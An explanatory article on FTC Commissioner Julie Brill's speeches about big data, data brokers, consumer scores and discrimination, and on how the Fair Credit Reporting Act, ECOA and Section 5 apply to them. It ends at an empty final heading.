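# Julie Brill at the Federal Trade Commission on big data, algorithms and discrimination

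## Brill, the FTC and the problem of automated decisions about consumers

Julie Brill is an American lawyer who served as a commissioner of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from April 6, 2010 to March 31, 2016. From 2012 on, she gave a series of speeches about "big data", the very large and varied stores of consumer data that companies analyse to find patterns and make predictions. She focused on how companies use the predictions. For example, an algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that a computer carries out, can determine which loan advertisement a person sees or whether a phone company will open an account for them. Brill thought such analysis could have very large benefits but could also disadvantage poor and minority consumers. She thought regulators knew too little about how companies used the data to tell whether this was happening.

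### Brill and the Commission

Before joining the FTC, Brill was an assistant attorney general in Vermont for more than 20 years, then headed consumer protection and antitrust at the North Carolina Department of Justice, according to the agency's biography, *Julie Brill*. President Obama appointed Brill, a Democrat, to a term ending September 25, 2016, and the Senate confirmed her unanimously (FTC, 2010). She left about six months early. Carson, in *Brill resigns from FTC, heads to private practice*, reported that she was joining the law firm Hogan Lovells as co-director of its privacy and cybersecurity practice.

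The FTC enforces US consumer protection and competition law. It protects personal data through statutes for particular kinds of information, such as credit reports and children's data, and through Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In a Columbia University address, *Navigating the "Trackless Ocean"* (2015), Brill counted nearly 100 Section 5 actions over data practices in about 15 years. One was against the seller of a flashlight app for phones. The FTC believed the app also collected the phone's precise location, which the company had left out of its privacy policy.

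Five commissioners head the agency and decide by vote, so a speech by one of them does not bind the Commission. This matters with Brill because she was willing to go further than her colleagues. The Commission's May 2014 study of companies that trade in personal data, *Data Brokers* (FTC, 2014), is a clear example. The FTC (2014) announced that the commissioners had voted 4–0 to issue it, with Commissioner Terrell McSweeny not taking part. A majority backed its detailed recommendations to Congress, and commissioners who differed on a point explained their views in footnotes or separate statements. Joshua Wright expressed doubt in the footnotes that the evidence justified some of the consumer controls the majority wanted. Brill (2014) supported the whole report in her own statement, but also asked Congress to impose legal duties that the majority had not proposed.

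### Scores, proxies, data brokers and segments

A score is a number that an algorithm produces to predict how a person will behave, such as whether they will repay a loan. The familiar kind is the credit score, which reduces a credit report to one number on a scale of risk. Lenders used credit scores first, and car insurers later began using them to help set premiums. An alternative score draws partly or wholly on data from outside the traditional credit file, such as shopping history or social media use. Some companies also score people on how likely they are to respond to a marketing campaign, or on how much influence they have over others.

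A proxy is a seemingly neutral piece of data that stands in for a trait such as race. Location is often a proxy. In her statement on the data broker report, Brill pointed to "aggregated" credit scores, which average the scores of five to 15 neighbouring households. Calculating such a score requires no data on ethnicity, but where neighbours tend to share an ethnic background, the score may follow ethnicity closely, and any one resident can do little to change it.

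Ordinary purchases can also reveal sensitive information. Brill's standard example was the retailer Target, which analysed what customers bought to estimate which of them were pregnant and when their babies were due, and then sent coupons based on those estimates. At Fordham University, in *Big Data, Big Issues* (2012), she asked her audience to suppose that Target had used only innocuous data, such as a customer buying lotion and, some months later, newborn-size diapers. The result would still be a prediction about health. In *Big Data and Consumer Privacy*, Brill (2014) added that she had no information that Target had sold the predictions, or that selling them would have broken the law.

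Data brokers are companies that compile and sell profiles of people they usually have no direct dealings with. In December 2012 the FTC ordered nine of them, including Acxiom, Datalogix and CoreLogic, to explain how they worked, and their answers became the basis of the 2014 report. One of the nine held data on 1.4 billion consumer transactions, and another was adding three billion records a month. The nine got most of their data from other brokers, and seven of them traded with each other, so the FTC concluded that consumers would find it virtually impossible to trace the source of a given fact. Their products fell into three groups: marketing products, "risk mitigation" products for checking identities and spotting fraud, and websites for looking people up.

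Data brokers sort consumers by shared traits into named groups called segments, which much of the marketing trade relies on. A broker starts with raw facts such as age and address and adds inferences to them. For example, a boating licence might suggest an interest in boats, and buying two Fords in a row might suggest loyalty to Ford. For the simplest segments, the broker selects everyone who meets set criteria. "Soccer Moms" might include all women between 21 and 45 who have children and have bought sporting goods in the past two years. Brokers build other segments with predictive models. A broker might work out what else people who bought camping gear last year have in common, then search its database for everyone with those characteristics, so the segment can include people who have never bought camping gear.

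One broker had 3,000 segments for nearly every US consumer. Many were harmless, such as "Dog Owner", but others sorted people by income, age or ethnicity. "Urban Scramble" and "Mobile Mixers" both had a high concentration of low-income Latino and African-American consumers. "Rural Everlasting" consisted of single people over 66 with little education and few assets. "Financially Challenged" consisted of people in their prime working years, many of them single parents, with some of the lowest incomes. Some brokers also sold an "Assimilation Code", which measured how far a consumer had assimilated to the English language.

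### From advertisements to eligibility

Brill did not object to the analysis itself. At Fordham she listed benefits such as cheaper health care, traffic routing that saves drivers time, and early detection of infections in newborns, which can save lives. She also described a United Nations project that looked for early signs of job losses and disease outbreaks in text messages and public social media posts. At Princeton two years later, she added efforts to keep pupils from dropping out of high school, more efficient electricity use, and live information for emergency crews. She also said credit scores had widened access to credit and made lending decisions more objective than the personal judgments they replaced.

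In her speech *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms*, given at New York University on February 28, 2015, Brill (2015) focused on particular uses of algorithms and wanted people to stop talking about "decisions" as if they were all alike. She placed decisions along a range because they raise different problems and come under different laws.

Brill put marketing at one end of the range of automated decisions. Companies collect data on what people do, use it to build profiles and segments, and let software choose which advertisements each person sees. A group of consumers might see advertisements for high-interest payday loans but none for the cheaper entry-level products of ordinary banks. Some would click, and could end up with a more expensive loan than their finances required, even though no lender had turned them down for anything. The FTC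 Act prohibits unfair or deceptive marketing, but Brill observed that US law generally does not cover the data companies use in marketing decisions or the results of the algorithms that determine who sees which advertisement.

Eligibility decisions, at the other end, determine whether and on what terms a person gets credit, insurance, a job or housing. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which Congress passed in 1970, gives people rights over the reports that companies use to make these decisions.

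Companies use risk mitigation products to check whether a customer is who she claims to be, or whether a purchase is likely to be fraudulent. A phone company may refuse to open an account because of an unfavorable result, even if the underlying data is wrong, and the customer may never learn why. Brill said that an important share of these products fell outside the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

Brill's range follows how the law treats a decision more closely than how much harm the decision can do. A borrower steered by advertisements into a series of payday loans may well lose more than someone who has to find another phone company. The same data can also be used at both ends of the range. The Commission gave the example of a consumer segment called "Diabetes Interest", which a maker of sugar-free food could use to offer discounts and an insurer could use to classify people as higher risks.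 At Columbia, Brill argued that the label "marketing" understates some of what is at stake.

### Three challenges

In October 2013, Brill named three of the most vexing privacy problems of big data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Commissioner Brill and the Broader Privacy Call to Arms*: the difficulties facing the FCRA, the opacity of data brokers, and the "Internet of Things", meaning everyday objects that collect data and send it over the internet. Eleven months later, at an FTC workshop on whether big data was a tool for inclusion or exclusion, her emphasis had moved from privacy towards discrimination. Brill (2014), in *Remarks at the FTC Workshop on "Big Data"*, spoke about scores, data brokers' segments, and companies' analysis of their own customers.

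Among scores, Brill worried mainly about the newer, alternative ones. Companies were already using them for eligibility decisions, and the FCRA applied when they did. But nobody had examined them as closely as the FTC and the Federal Reserve had examined traditional credit scores, which the two agencies had found to be largely free of proxies for race or ethnicity. It was therefore unclear whether alternative scores put some racial or ethnic groups at a disadvantage. Brill urged companies to check their own models without waiting for Congress or the agencies, and she had a recent example of research that led to a correction. In August 2014 the scoring company FICO changed how its credit score treated medical debts in collection. Research by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, another federal agency, had found that the old score underrated people whose debts in collection were mostly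 medical, since they repaid about as reliably as people with scores some 10 points higher.

Segments were a problem because brokers tracked characteristics such as race, religion, sexual orientation, income and health, and sold the results to clients who could use them for purposes ranging from advertising to deciding whether to do business with a person.

Brill argued that even a common practice, such as a company studying its own customers without using a data broker so it can offer loyal shoppers better deals, could leave certain groups worse off without anyone intending it. At New York University she gave the hypothetical example of a firm that tries to tell "good" customers from "troublesome" ones and ends up dividing them along racial lines. She cited a *Harvard Business Review* article by Michael Schrage for the view that such results are inevitable, but she did not name a company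 where this had happened.

### The same list in two hands

Brill discussed payday loans in at least four speeches because they show how the effect of a consumer list depends on who buys it. At Columbia, her example was the "Financially Challenged" segment, which a bank could use to offer people a safe, low-cost alternative to check cashing and payday loans, while a payday lender could use the same data to find new borrowers. She cited FTC consumer guidance in which a $15 fee for a two-week loan equals an annual rate of 391 percent. (The figure fits a $100 loan, on which the fee is 15 percent for each of the year's roughly 26 two-week periods.) She also cited studies linking payday loans with evictions, bankruptcies and closed bank accounts. Those links were correlations, and people already in difficulty are the most likely to take out a payday loan.

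Brill did not claim to know whether lenders used segments this way. "It all depends on how these products are actually used," she told the workshop. She was blunter in the Los Angeles Times' *FTC calls for curbs on consumer data collection* (2014): "We don't really know very much about how these segments are used." At the workshop she also pointed out that the Commission's May 2014 report had not tried to analyse the harms that might come from segmenting poor or minority communities. In her statement on that report, she had written that nothing in it suggested that brokers or their clients were breaking anti-discrimination laws. She did think it foreseeable that companies would use data that closely tracks race or similar traits to treat people differently.

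Peggy Hudson of the Direct Marketing Association told the Los Angeles Times that after two years and thousands of pages of documents the FTC had found no actual harm to consumers, only potential misuses "that do not occur". She was right that most of the risks the Commission listed were only possibilities, such as an insurer taking membership of the "Biker Enthusiasts" segment as a sign of risky behaviour. But the FTC's study did not analyse what happened to people in the poorer segments, so it could not show that they were unharmed. In 2014 Brill was arguing for finding out whether discrimination was happening, and she gave this as one of her reasons for wanting a law on data brokers.

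Brill also had an answer that did not depend on discrimination. At Princeton she addressed the argument that predictions about health or money do no harm, and may even help people, as long as nobody uses them illegally. She replied that this ignored consumers' growing concern about companies collecting their most sensitive information for purposes they do not know about and cannot control. She saw this as damage to privacy and autonomy. If she was right, a secret profile is objectionable even when the buyer is the bank with the cheap account. This will not persuade anyone who counts only measurable losses, and Brill and the marketers disagreed partly about whether other harms count, as well as about missing data.

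### Speeches and writings

Brill spoke about privacy from her first year in office. In the FTC's list of her work to October 2012, *Speeches, Articles, and Statements by Julie Brill, Commissioner*, the Fordham speech is the first with "big data" in its title. Her main speeches and writings on the subject are:

- March 2, 2012: *Big Data, Big Issues*, Fordham University School of Law
- June 26, 2013: *Reclaim Your Name*, Computers, Freedom and Privacy Conference, Washington
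- August 15, 2013: *Demanding Transparency from Data Brokers*, an opinion article in the *Washington Post*
- October 23, 2013: *A Call to Arms*, Polytechnic Institute of New York University
- February 20, 2014: *Big Data and Consumer Privacy*, Princeton University
- May 27, 2014: statement on the *Data Brokers* report
- September 15, 2014: remarks at the FTC's big data workshop
- January 28, 2015: *It's Getting Real*, Carnegie Mellon University
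- February 28, 2015: *Scalable Approaches to Transparency and Accountability in Decisionmaking Algorithms*, New York University
- April 1, 2015: *Navigating the "Trackless Ocean"*, Columbia University

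## How the Fair Credit Reporting Act applies to scores, and where it stops

At the September 2014 workshop, Brill called the FCRA "our nation's first 'big data' law" because Congress wrote it to deal with an earlier version of the same problem. After the Second World War, businesses formed cooperatives to share information about customers who had defaulted or fallen behind on loans. The cooperatives merged into larger credit bureaus, which by the 1960s had files on millions of Americans and could draw inferences from them that nobody could have drawn ten years before.

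Brill told her New York University audience that before credit reports, people got loans because they knew the local banker or had a good reputation in town. Credit reports let people borrow from strangers. They also gave credit bureaus power over people's lives, and their data could be old, incomplete or wrong. Congress responded by passing the FCRA in 1970, and it took effect in April 1971.

Brill drew a lesson for business from this history. Credit scoring grew even though the Act made credit bureaus open their files to consumers and deal with errors. This is good evidence that a data business can survive such rules, but weaker evidence that the rules helped it grow, since lenders already had strong reasons to want a quick and cheap way of judging borrowers.

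### What counts as a consumer report

The Act's duties apply to "consumer reports". A consumer report is a communication from a consumer reporting agency that bears on a person's creditworthiness, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or mode of living. The information must also be used, expected to be used, or collected to help decide whether the person is eligible for credit, insurance, a job or another benefit that the Act lists. Renting a flat counts because the list includes a business's legitimate need for information in a transaction that the consumer starts. A consumer reporting agency is anyone who, usually for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information on consumers to supply such reports to others.

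*Big Data* (2016), the FTC's report on the workshop, cited a 1996 appeals court decision, *Trans Union Corp. v. FTC*, in observing that almost any information about consumers arguably satisfies the part of the definition about personal characteristics. In practice, therefore, whether the Act applies usually depends on what the information is for. The "Diabetes Interest" segment is outside the Act when a food company uses it to offer discounts, but could fall under it if a broker sold it to insurers to help them decide whom to cover.

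The definition does not require the data to come from a credit file. A traditional credit score compares a borrower's record, such as late payments, with how people with similar records later repaid. An alternative score makes the same comparison with other kinds of data. The Commission said it would apply the same legal standards to both.

### What the agency must do

A consumer reporting agency may supply reports only for the purposes the Act permits. Before it sells a report to a new customer, it must have the customer identify itself, certify what it wants the report for, and certify that it will not use it for anything else. The agency must make a reasonable effort to verify the customer's identity and stated purpose. It must also give its customers a notice explaining their duties.

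Agencies must follow reasonable procedures to ensure the "maximum possible accuracy" of their reports. They must let people see the information held on them and correct errors. When an agency gives an employer public records that could hurt someone's chances of employment, it must also either tell the person that it is reporting the records or keep strict procedures for making sure they are complete and up to date.

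One case from Brill's term shows why accuracy matters. InfoTrack, an Illinois company, checked job applicants against the National Sex Offender Registry. According to the FTC, many registry entries had no date of birth before autumn 2011, so InfoTrack matched people by first and last name. When it found several offenders with the applicant's name, it reported a "possible match" and sent the employer all of their records. An applicant with no criminal record could lose a job this way. In 2014, InfoTrack and its owner agreed to a $1 million penalty. The FTC suspended all but $60,000 because they could not pay the rest.

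### Spokeo and Instant Checkmate

Spokeo, a data broker, built profiles of people from hundreds of sources, including social networks. The profiles could include a person's address, age range, hobbies, ethnicity and religion. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction and Other Relief* (2012), filed on the FTC's behalf, described how Spokeo sold these profiles to employers. The company bought thousands of advertising keywords, including terms for employment background checks. It put a "recruiters" tab at the top of its home page, offered special subscriptions to human resources staff, and urged recruiters to "Explore Beyond the Resume."

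The government alleged that Spokeo was therefore a consumer reporting agency and had ignored its duties on permissible purpose, accuracy and notices to users. It also accused the company of posting endorsements by its own employees as if they came from independent customers. Spokeo settled for $800,000. The FTC described the case as its first on selling internet and social media data for employment screening.

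Instant Checkmate, in San Diego, sold background reports that could include past addresses, marriage and divorce records, and arrests. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2014) quoted the company's website, which promoted the reports as a way to check out tenants "before they rent." The company also ran ads that appeared when people searched for background checks on nannies, babysitters, maids and housekeepers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Consent Order* (2014) set the penalty at $525,000, the same figure the FTC announced. The Commission's 2016 report lists it as $550,000, apparently by mistake.

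Both companies had published disclaimers saying they were not consumer reporting agencies and that customers must not use their data for purposes the FCRA covers. The government argued that the disclaimers failed because the Act's coverage depends on how people use a report, or are expected to use it. Instant Checkmate advertised its reports to landlords and employers, so it must have expected them to use the reports for screening. Spokeo added its disclaimer in 2010, after at least two years of selling to recruiters. It did not cut off those customers or otherwise make sure they stopped using the profiles for hiring.

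On this reasoning, a disclaimer might help a company whose conduct matched it. A people-search site that never sought employers or landlords as customers, and had no other reason to expect them, could sell much the same profiles without being covered by the Act. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the argument. Instant Checkmate neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

Brill voted for both settlements. In a June 2013 speech, between the two cases, she said that some apps and online services had "wandered into FCRA territory", and that some companies might be doing so unwittingly. The FTC had already sent warning letters to marketers of background-screening apps and to several data brokers. She thought it would be hard to reach everyone, because cheap storage and computing power had opened the business to so many small firms. Spokeo is less likely to have been unaware that the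 law might apply to it, since it had built part of its website specifically for recruiters.

### What the company using the report must do

A company that turns someone down for credit, insurance, a job or housing because of a consumer report must send an "adverse action" notice. Employers must also notify the person before they act. A company that charges someone more for credit or insurance because of a report must send a "risk-based pricing" notice. The notices tell people that a report counted against them, so that they can check it and correct any mistakes. The pricing notice is especially useful because a person who gets an account on worse terms may not otherwise realise there is a problem.

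The FTC brought two large cases over pricing notices during Brill's term. In 2013 it alleged that Time Warner Cable used consumer reports to decide which customers had to pay a deposit, but did not send those customers the notice. The company paid $1.9 million. In 2015 the FTC alleged that Sprint put customers with lower credit scores into a programme with an extra monthly fee without giving them proper notices. Sprint paid $2.95 million and agreed to send corrected notices to customers who had received incomplete ones.

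Neither company is a lender in the ordinary sense, so these cases show how far the Act reaches into everyday business. They also show how little it requires. The FTC described the companies' mistake as failing to tell customers why they were paying more. The Act gives people a chance to correct inaccurate data, but it generally does not stop a company from charging more based on accurate data.

### A credit application without a name

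In its 2016 report, the FTC used an example to examine whether companies could avoid the Act by making data anonymous. In the example, a lender asks an applicant for her zip code and details of her social media use and shopping, removes her name and other identifying details, and sends the rest to an analytics firm. The firm assesses the creditworthiness of people in that zip code with similar habits and sends back a score, grade or recommendation, knowing that the lender will use it for a credit decision.

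The firm never learns who the applicant is, and its analysis describes a group. The Commission said it would probably still treat the analysis as a consumer report, because the lender uses facts about the applicant to get an analysis of people like her, then uses it to make a decision about her. She would then have the usual rights under the Act.

This was a change from a 2011 report on 40 years of the FCRA, in which FTC staff wrote that information that does not identify a specific consumer is not a consumer report, even if a company uses it partly to decide eligibility. In footnote 85 of the 2016 report, the Commission said it did not believe this was accurate. If a firm prepares a report for eligibility purposes with reference to a particular consumer or set of consumers, such as those who have applied for credit, removing their names does not change whether it is a consumer report. Under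 the staff's reading, a lender could have avoided the Act by deleting the identifying fields from an application before sending it off.

The Commission contrasted this with a case in which a firm publishes an average credit score for every zip code in the country, and another company finds the list through a search engine and uses it to shape its general policies. The firm is probably not a consumer reporting agency, and the list is probably not a consumer report, because the firm did not prepare it with a particular consumer in mind.

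An applicant whose zip code counts against her may be refused in either situation, but her rights are much weaker when the lender relies on the general list. If the lender turns her down or charges her more because of the list, she can ask in writing for the nature of the information, and the lender must tell her. She has no right to see and correct a file, and a correction would rarely help, since an accurate average for a zip code can still be wrong about her. Using zip codes this way could also break anti-discrimination laws, which apply separately.

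The Commission was describing how it would use its enforcement powers, and it repeatedly used the word "likely". It also said that whether the Act covered a practice would depend on the facts of each case.

### Marketing and risk mitigation

Brill thought the FCRA was worth preserving but said big data "strains the seams" of it. In her 2013 speech, she gave the example of eBureau, a company that ranked potential customers using facts such as occupation, salary, home value and spending on luxury goods or pet food. Businesses used these "e-scores" to decide whom to approach and on what terms. Brill acknowledged that the scores arguably fell outside the Act, because companies used them for marketing rather than for final decisions on eligibility.

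She then asked what would happen if lenders closed their branches and phone lines and sold loans almost entirely online. A consumer might see only the offers selected using her e-score. She would not know whether the score had led to a higher interest rate, and she could not correct it if it was wrong. The marketing score would then have much the same effect as an eligibility decision, but the consumer would receive no notice. This is less serious for people who can easily find and compare other offers than for those who take the first loan they see.

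It is harder to say whether the Act covers risk mitigation products, which check identity and look for fraud. In her FTC statement on the data broker report, Brill pointed out that calling a product risk mitigation does not by itself exempt it from the Act. But she thought the Act probably did not cover a phone company checking whether an applicant's Social Security number had links to fraud. Companies also disclosed so little about these products that it would be very hard to detect a use that the Act did cover.

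One practical objection to giving people the same rights over fraud checks as over credit reports is that a fraudster could use a right of correction to remove accurate warnings. Brill agreed that correction must not work that way, but replied that one of the nine brokers in the FTC's study already let consumers see some of this data, and that credit bureaus had long allowed corrections while keeping their reports accurate. Her examples make it hard to argue that access is unworkable, though credit bureaus deal mostly with honest borrowers, unlike fraud databases, which are designed to identify fraudsters.

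### Data a company collects itself

The FCRA does not apply when a company makes decisions about its customers using data from its own dealings with them. The 2011 staff report added that an opinion based only on those dealings is also exempt, and a score would seem to count as such an opinion.

Brill expected this exemption to matter more as cheap sensors spread. There were about 25 billion connected devices when she spoke in 2015, and she cited an estimate that there would be 50 billion within five years. The FCRA covered the credit scores that car insurers used, but an insurer could instead ask drivers to install a sensor that detects risky driving, and charge more to anyone who refused. Brill called this a "DIY" approach to credit reporting. The Act's rules on access and accuracy would not apply, because the insurer would be collecting the data for itself.

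The sensor may well be a better basis for a premium than a credit score, since it measures how the person drives, and the driver at least knows it is there. But if it wrongly records a passenger's dropped phone as hard braking, the FCRA gives the driver no right to see or dispute the reading, as she could with an error in her credit report.

The exemption may not cover companies that send their own data to an outside firm for evaluation. In its 2016 report, the Commission said that if an unaffiliated firm regularly evaluates companies' own data and gives them the results for eligibility decisions, the firm is probably a consumer reporting agency and the companies are probably users of consumer reports. An insurer that sent its sensor readings to such a firm for a risk rating could therefore bring both of them under the Act, while an insurer with its own analysts could produce the same rating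 without doing so. This favors large companies, which can more easily afford to do the work themselves, regardless of how they treat consumers.

### The law since Brill left

In May 2016, about six weeks after Brill left the FTC, the Supreme Court ruled in *Spokeo v. Robins*, a private lawsuit under the FCRA. It held that a plaintiff needs a concrete injury to sue and that a bare procedural violation of the Act is not enough. This makes government enforcement more important for errors whose effects are hard to trace.

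The FTC has continued to bring cases, including a second one with FCRA charges against Instant Checkmate, this time along with TruthFinder and three other companies. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) settled that case. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) also enforces the Act, as the law firm Wiley explains in *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, an overview for companies that buy or sell data.

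In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule to bring more data brokers under the FCRA. A broker selling information about a person's income, credit history, credit score or debt payments would generally have counted as a consumer reporting agency, whatever the buyer used the information for. Brokers could no longer have avoided the Act by selling a list of people with low incomes only to advertisers. For other data, such as shopping habits and hobbies, coverage would mostly still have depended on the information's purpose. The CFPB withdrew the proposal in May 2025, saying that a rule was not necessary or appropriate at that time.

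Congress has since restricted one marketing use. When someone applies for a mortgage, credit bureaus can sell that fact to competing lenders, who then contact the applicant. The Homebuyers Privacy Protection Act, which took effect in March 2026, amended the FCRA to limit these sales. It did not change the definition of a consumer report, so whether the FCRA covers most alternative scores still depends on how companies use them, as it did when Brill was a commissioner.

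## Discrimination and unfairness in the 2014 workshop and the 2016 report

The FCRA rarely stops a company from acting on accurate data, but anti-discrimination law sometimes does. The FTC held a workshop on September 15, 2014, partly to discuss how anti-discrimination law and Section 5's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices applied to companies that use data to judge poor and minority consumers.

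### The workshop and the report

Four panels of academics, officials, consumer advocates, lawyers and industry representatives discussed current uses of big data, possible future uses, the law, and good practice for companies. The public sent in 65 comments. In its report of January 6, 2016, the FTC drew on the panels, the comments, recent research, and a March 2014 seminar on alternative scores. Brill was one of the four commissioners named on the report.

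The 2016 report covered only commercial uses of consumer data. It dealt with what companies do with data after collecting, compiling and analysing it, stages which the Commission's earlier data broker study had covered. The report concentrated on low-income and underserved people and mostly left consent and security aside.

The Commission described several benefits for these groups. Schools had used data to find candidates for advanced classes whom teachers had not recommended. LexisNexis sold a score called RiskView that used data on education, professional licences and property, which could help people without a credit history to borrow. Google had found that emphasising grades and "brainteaser" interview questions produced a homogeneous workforce, and it switched to structured questions about behaviour.

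The risks included judging people by what others had done. Commenters told the FTC that some credit card companies had cut customers' limits because other people who shopped at the same places had poor repayment records. Data could also expose what people preferred to keep private. Researchers who combined Facebook "Likes" with a limited survey correctly predicted a man's sexual orientation 88 percent of the time. Another study found that people who applied for jobs online with a browser they had installed themselves, such as Firefox, performed better and changed jobs less often. An employer who hired on that basis could reject good applicants for a reason unrelated to the work, though the Commission did not name an employer that had done so.

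### Four questions for companies

The Commission suggested that companies ask whether their data was representative, whether their models accounted for bias, how accurate their predictions were, and whether relying on them was fair.

Its example of unrepresentative data was Hurricane Sandy, which prompted more than 20 million tweets in 2012, most of them from Manhattan. Harder-hit places such as Breezy Point and Rockaway sent few, because fewer people there had smartphones and power cuts drained their batteries. Anyone using the tweets to decide where to send help would have chosen the wrong place. Boston dealt with a similar problem in an app that used residents' phones to detect potholes. Poorer residents were less likely to own smartphones, so the city also gave the app to municipal workers who covered every neighbourhood.

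Bias can come from past decisions. A hospital built a computer model to identify good medical school applicants from the records of earlier students, and the model reproduced the prejudices in earlier admissions decisions. Bias can also come from users. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names associated with African-Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records. She did not establish the cause, but suggested that the search engine might have learned to favour those advertisements because people clicked on them more often.

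On accuracy, the Commission cited Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu cases from search terms. Its estimates were good at first but later became badly wrong, possibly because news reports about flu led healthy people to search for it. How much such errors matter depends on the decision they affect. If 70 percent of people who buy diapers ignore an advertisement for baby formula, they lose very little. But if a phone company's fraud check flags people as risky because they do not use social media, some of them may be unable to get a contract.

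In the fairness example, by contrast, the prediction was apparently sound. One company had found that employees who lived near their work stayed in the job longer. Another left distance out of its hiring algorithm because neighbourhoods differ in their racial makeup. More data would not have shown whether using distance was fair.

The Commission accepted in a footnote that companies checking for bias might have to collect demographic information they would not otherwise want. It said they should tell consumers and offer them choices where appropriate.

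### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age or receipt of public assistance. The FTC, the Department of Justice and the CFPB are among the agencies that enforce it. In 2016 the Commission explained that there were typically two ways to prove a violation.

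Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected trait, such as marital status. A lender cannot refuse single people, or charge them more than married people, even if its data correctly shows that single people repay less reliably. In a 1999 case, the FTC alleged that Ford Motor Credit combined the incomes of married couples who applied jointly but not those of unmarried couples.

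Disparate impact means that a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. Even if nobody intended the harm, the rule is unlawful unless it serves a legitimate business need that the company cannot reasonably meet in a less harmful way. In 2008 and 2009 the FTC accused two mortgage lenders, Gateway and Golden Empire, of failing to monitor loan officers who charged minority borrowers more, a difference that credit risk did not explain. The theory matters for big data because a model can learn a proxy for race that nobody looked for.

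The Commission's own example was a lender that makes decisions by zip code. Suppose a lender turns down everyone who lives in the zip codes where its past borrowers defaulted most often. The figures here are invented:

| | Applicants | Refused under the zip-code rule | Refused on repayment records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 2,000 | 800 (40%) | 300 (15%) |
| White applicants | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 960 (12%) |

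Under the rule, the lender refuses Black applicants four times as often as white applicants. This is an unequal effect, so the lender needs a business justification. Suppose 8 percent of applicants in the listed zip codes would default, compared with 4 percent elsewhere. The rule would then cut the default rate from about 4.6 percent without screening to 4 percent, and avoiding losses is a legitimate need.

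But the lender could instead look at each applicant's own repayment record, which would nearly close the gap between the two groups. If 4 percent of the people it accepted still defaulted, the zip-code rule would probably be unlawful, since the lender could have protected itself equally well and made 340 more loans. If 4.5 percent defaulted, hardly better than with no screening, the lender would have a much stronger case for keeping its rule.

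All of this assumes the lender chose the zip codes for their default rates. Choosing them because of who lived there would be redlining, a form of disparate treatment.

### Advertising credit to one group

The workshop also discussed a lender whose data shows that single women are more likely than others to apply for subprime credit. The lender therefore shows them only advertisements for its subprime card, although some of them would qualify for its cheaper prime card.

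The Commission thought advertising a credit offer to a particular community was unlikely, by itself, to violate ECOA if anyone could apply. ECOA protects applicants, and a woman who sees only the subprime advertisement can still apply for the prime card. So Brill's example of payday lenders aiming advertisements at poor consumers would usually be lawful under ECOA, however much the loans cost.

The lender would break the law if it barred single women from the prime card. Regulation B, which implements ECOA, also prohibited statements that would discourage a reasonable person from applying because of a protected trait. Targeted advertising can affect who borrows and on what terms, and the Department of Justice has sometimes used a lender's advertising choices as evidence of lending discrimination.

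### Deception and unfairness under Section 5

ECOA covers only credit, while Section 5 applies to most businesses. A company violates Section 5's ban on deception if something it says or leaves out would probably mislead a reasonable customer on a point that matters to their choice. In 2008 the FTC sued CompuCredit, which had marketed a credit card partly on the ability to take cash advances. The company did not tell customers that it would use a behavioural scoring model to reduce their credit lines if they took cash advances or used the card for marriage counselling or at bars, pawn shops and massage parlours. In this part of the case, the FTC objected to the failure to disclose and did not claim that penalising people for seeing a marriage counsellor was unlawful in itself.

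A practice is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC has applied this test to companies that sell data to criminals. In 2006 it alleged that the data broker ChoicePoint had sold personal information on more than 163,000 people to identity thieves posing as legitimate customers, despite obvious warning signs. In 2015 it alleged that Sequoia One had sold payday loan applicants' Social Security and bank account numbers to companies that were not lenders, one of which took millions of dollars from their accounts. Only the Sequoia One case dates from Brill's time at the Commission.

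The Commission then cautiously extended the reasoning to discrimination. In the body of the report, it wrote that Section 5 "may also apply" when a company sells data products to customers who use them to discriminate, but it cited no case in which it had applied Section 5 this way. In the executive summary, it wrote more firmly that companies "must not" sell to customers they know, or have reason to know, will use the products for fraudulent or discriminatory purposes. The wording in the body better reflects how settled the theory was. A thief who empties a bank account causes a plain injury with no offsetting benefit, but a lender accused of discrimination can argue that its model makes credit cheaper for other borrowers.

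Brill had drawn a similar distinction in her Columbia speech nine months earlier. She borrowed an image from the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who had described hard cases as a "trackless ocean", and said Section 5 was "solid land" for privacy and data security. Her examples included a 2013 case over software for rented computers that could secretly log keystrokes and take webcam pictures. The FTC considered this unfair whatever the company had promised. She compared fairness in big data to "dead reckoning", the way a sailor estimates a ship's position without landmarks, and said the basic principles in some emerging areas were "incomplete or unclear".

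### Ohlhausen's argument from competition

Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen supported the 2016 report but attached a statement arguing that it discussed concerns about inaccurate data without enough economic context. Companies lose money when they misjudge people. If one lender rejects good borrowers in a poor area, a rival with a better algorithm can profit by lending to them. She thought poorer people might gain the most from this. Nearly all high-income people already have credit files and most are low risk, while low-income groups include both safe and risky borrowers whom lenders struggle to tell apart.

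This argument works for mistakes that a rival can discover and profit from correcting. But a lender does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its errors can last a long time. Competition may also be weakest for the people who most need it. The Commission cited a 2015 White House report on pricing, which warned that disadvantaged groups may face less competitive markets.

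Competition does even less for people whom an accurate prediction excludes. If single people default more often, a lender that charges them more has a competitive advantage over one that does not, though ECOA forbids the practice. An employer that prefers applicants who live nearby also gains an advantage if those applicants stay longer. Ohlhausen acknowledged in a footnote that some people feared big data would be too accurate. She replied that market forces would limit many of these harms, and she pointed to existing law for those that could undermine the market, such as lists of people vulnerable to scams.

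Her answer therefore depends partly on how much existing law covers. The Commission conceded that the laws it described did not address every potential misuse, but said that the report was "not intended to identify legal or policy gaps". Brill did identify gaps, including risk mitigation products that the FCRA did not cover. She wanted legislation, although the report she joined contained no call for it.

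### Passport and Rite Aid

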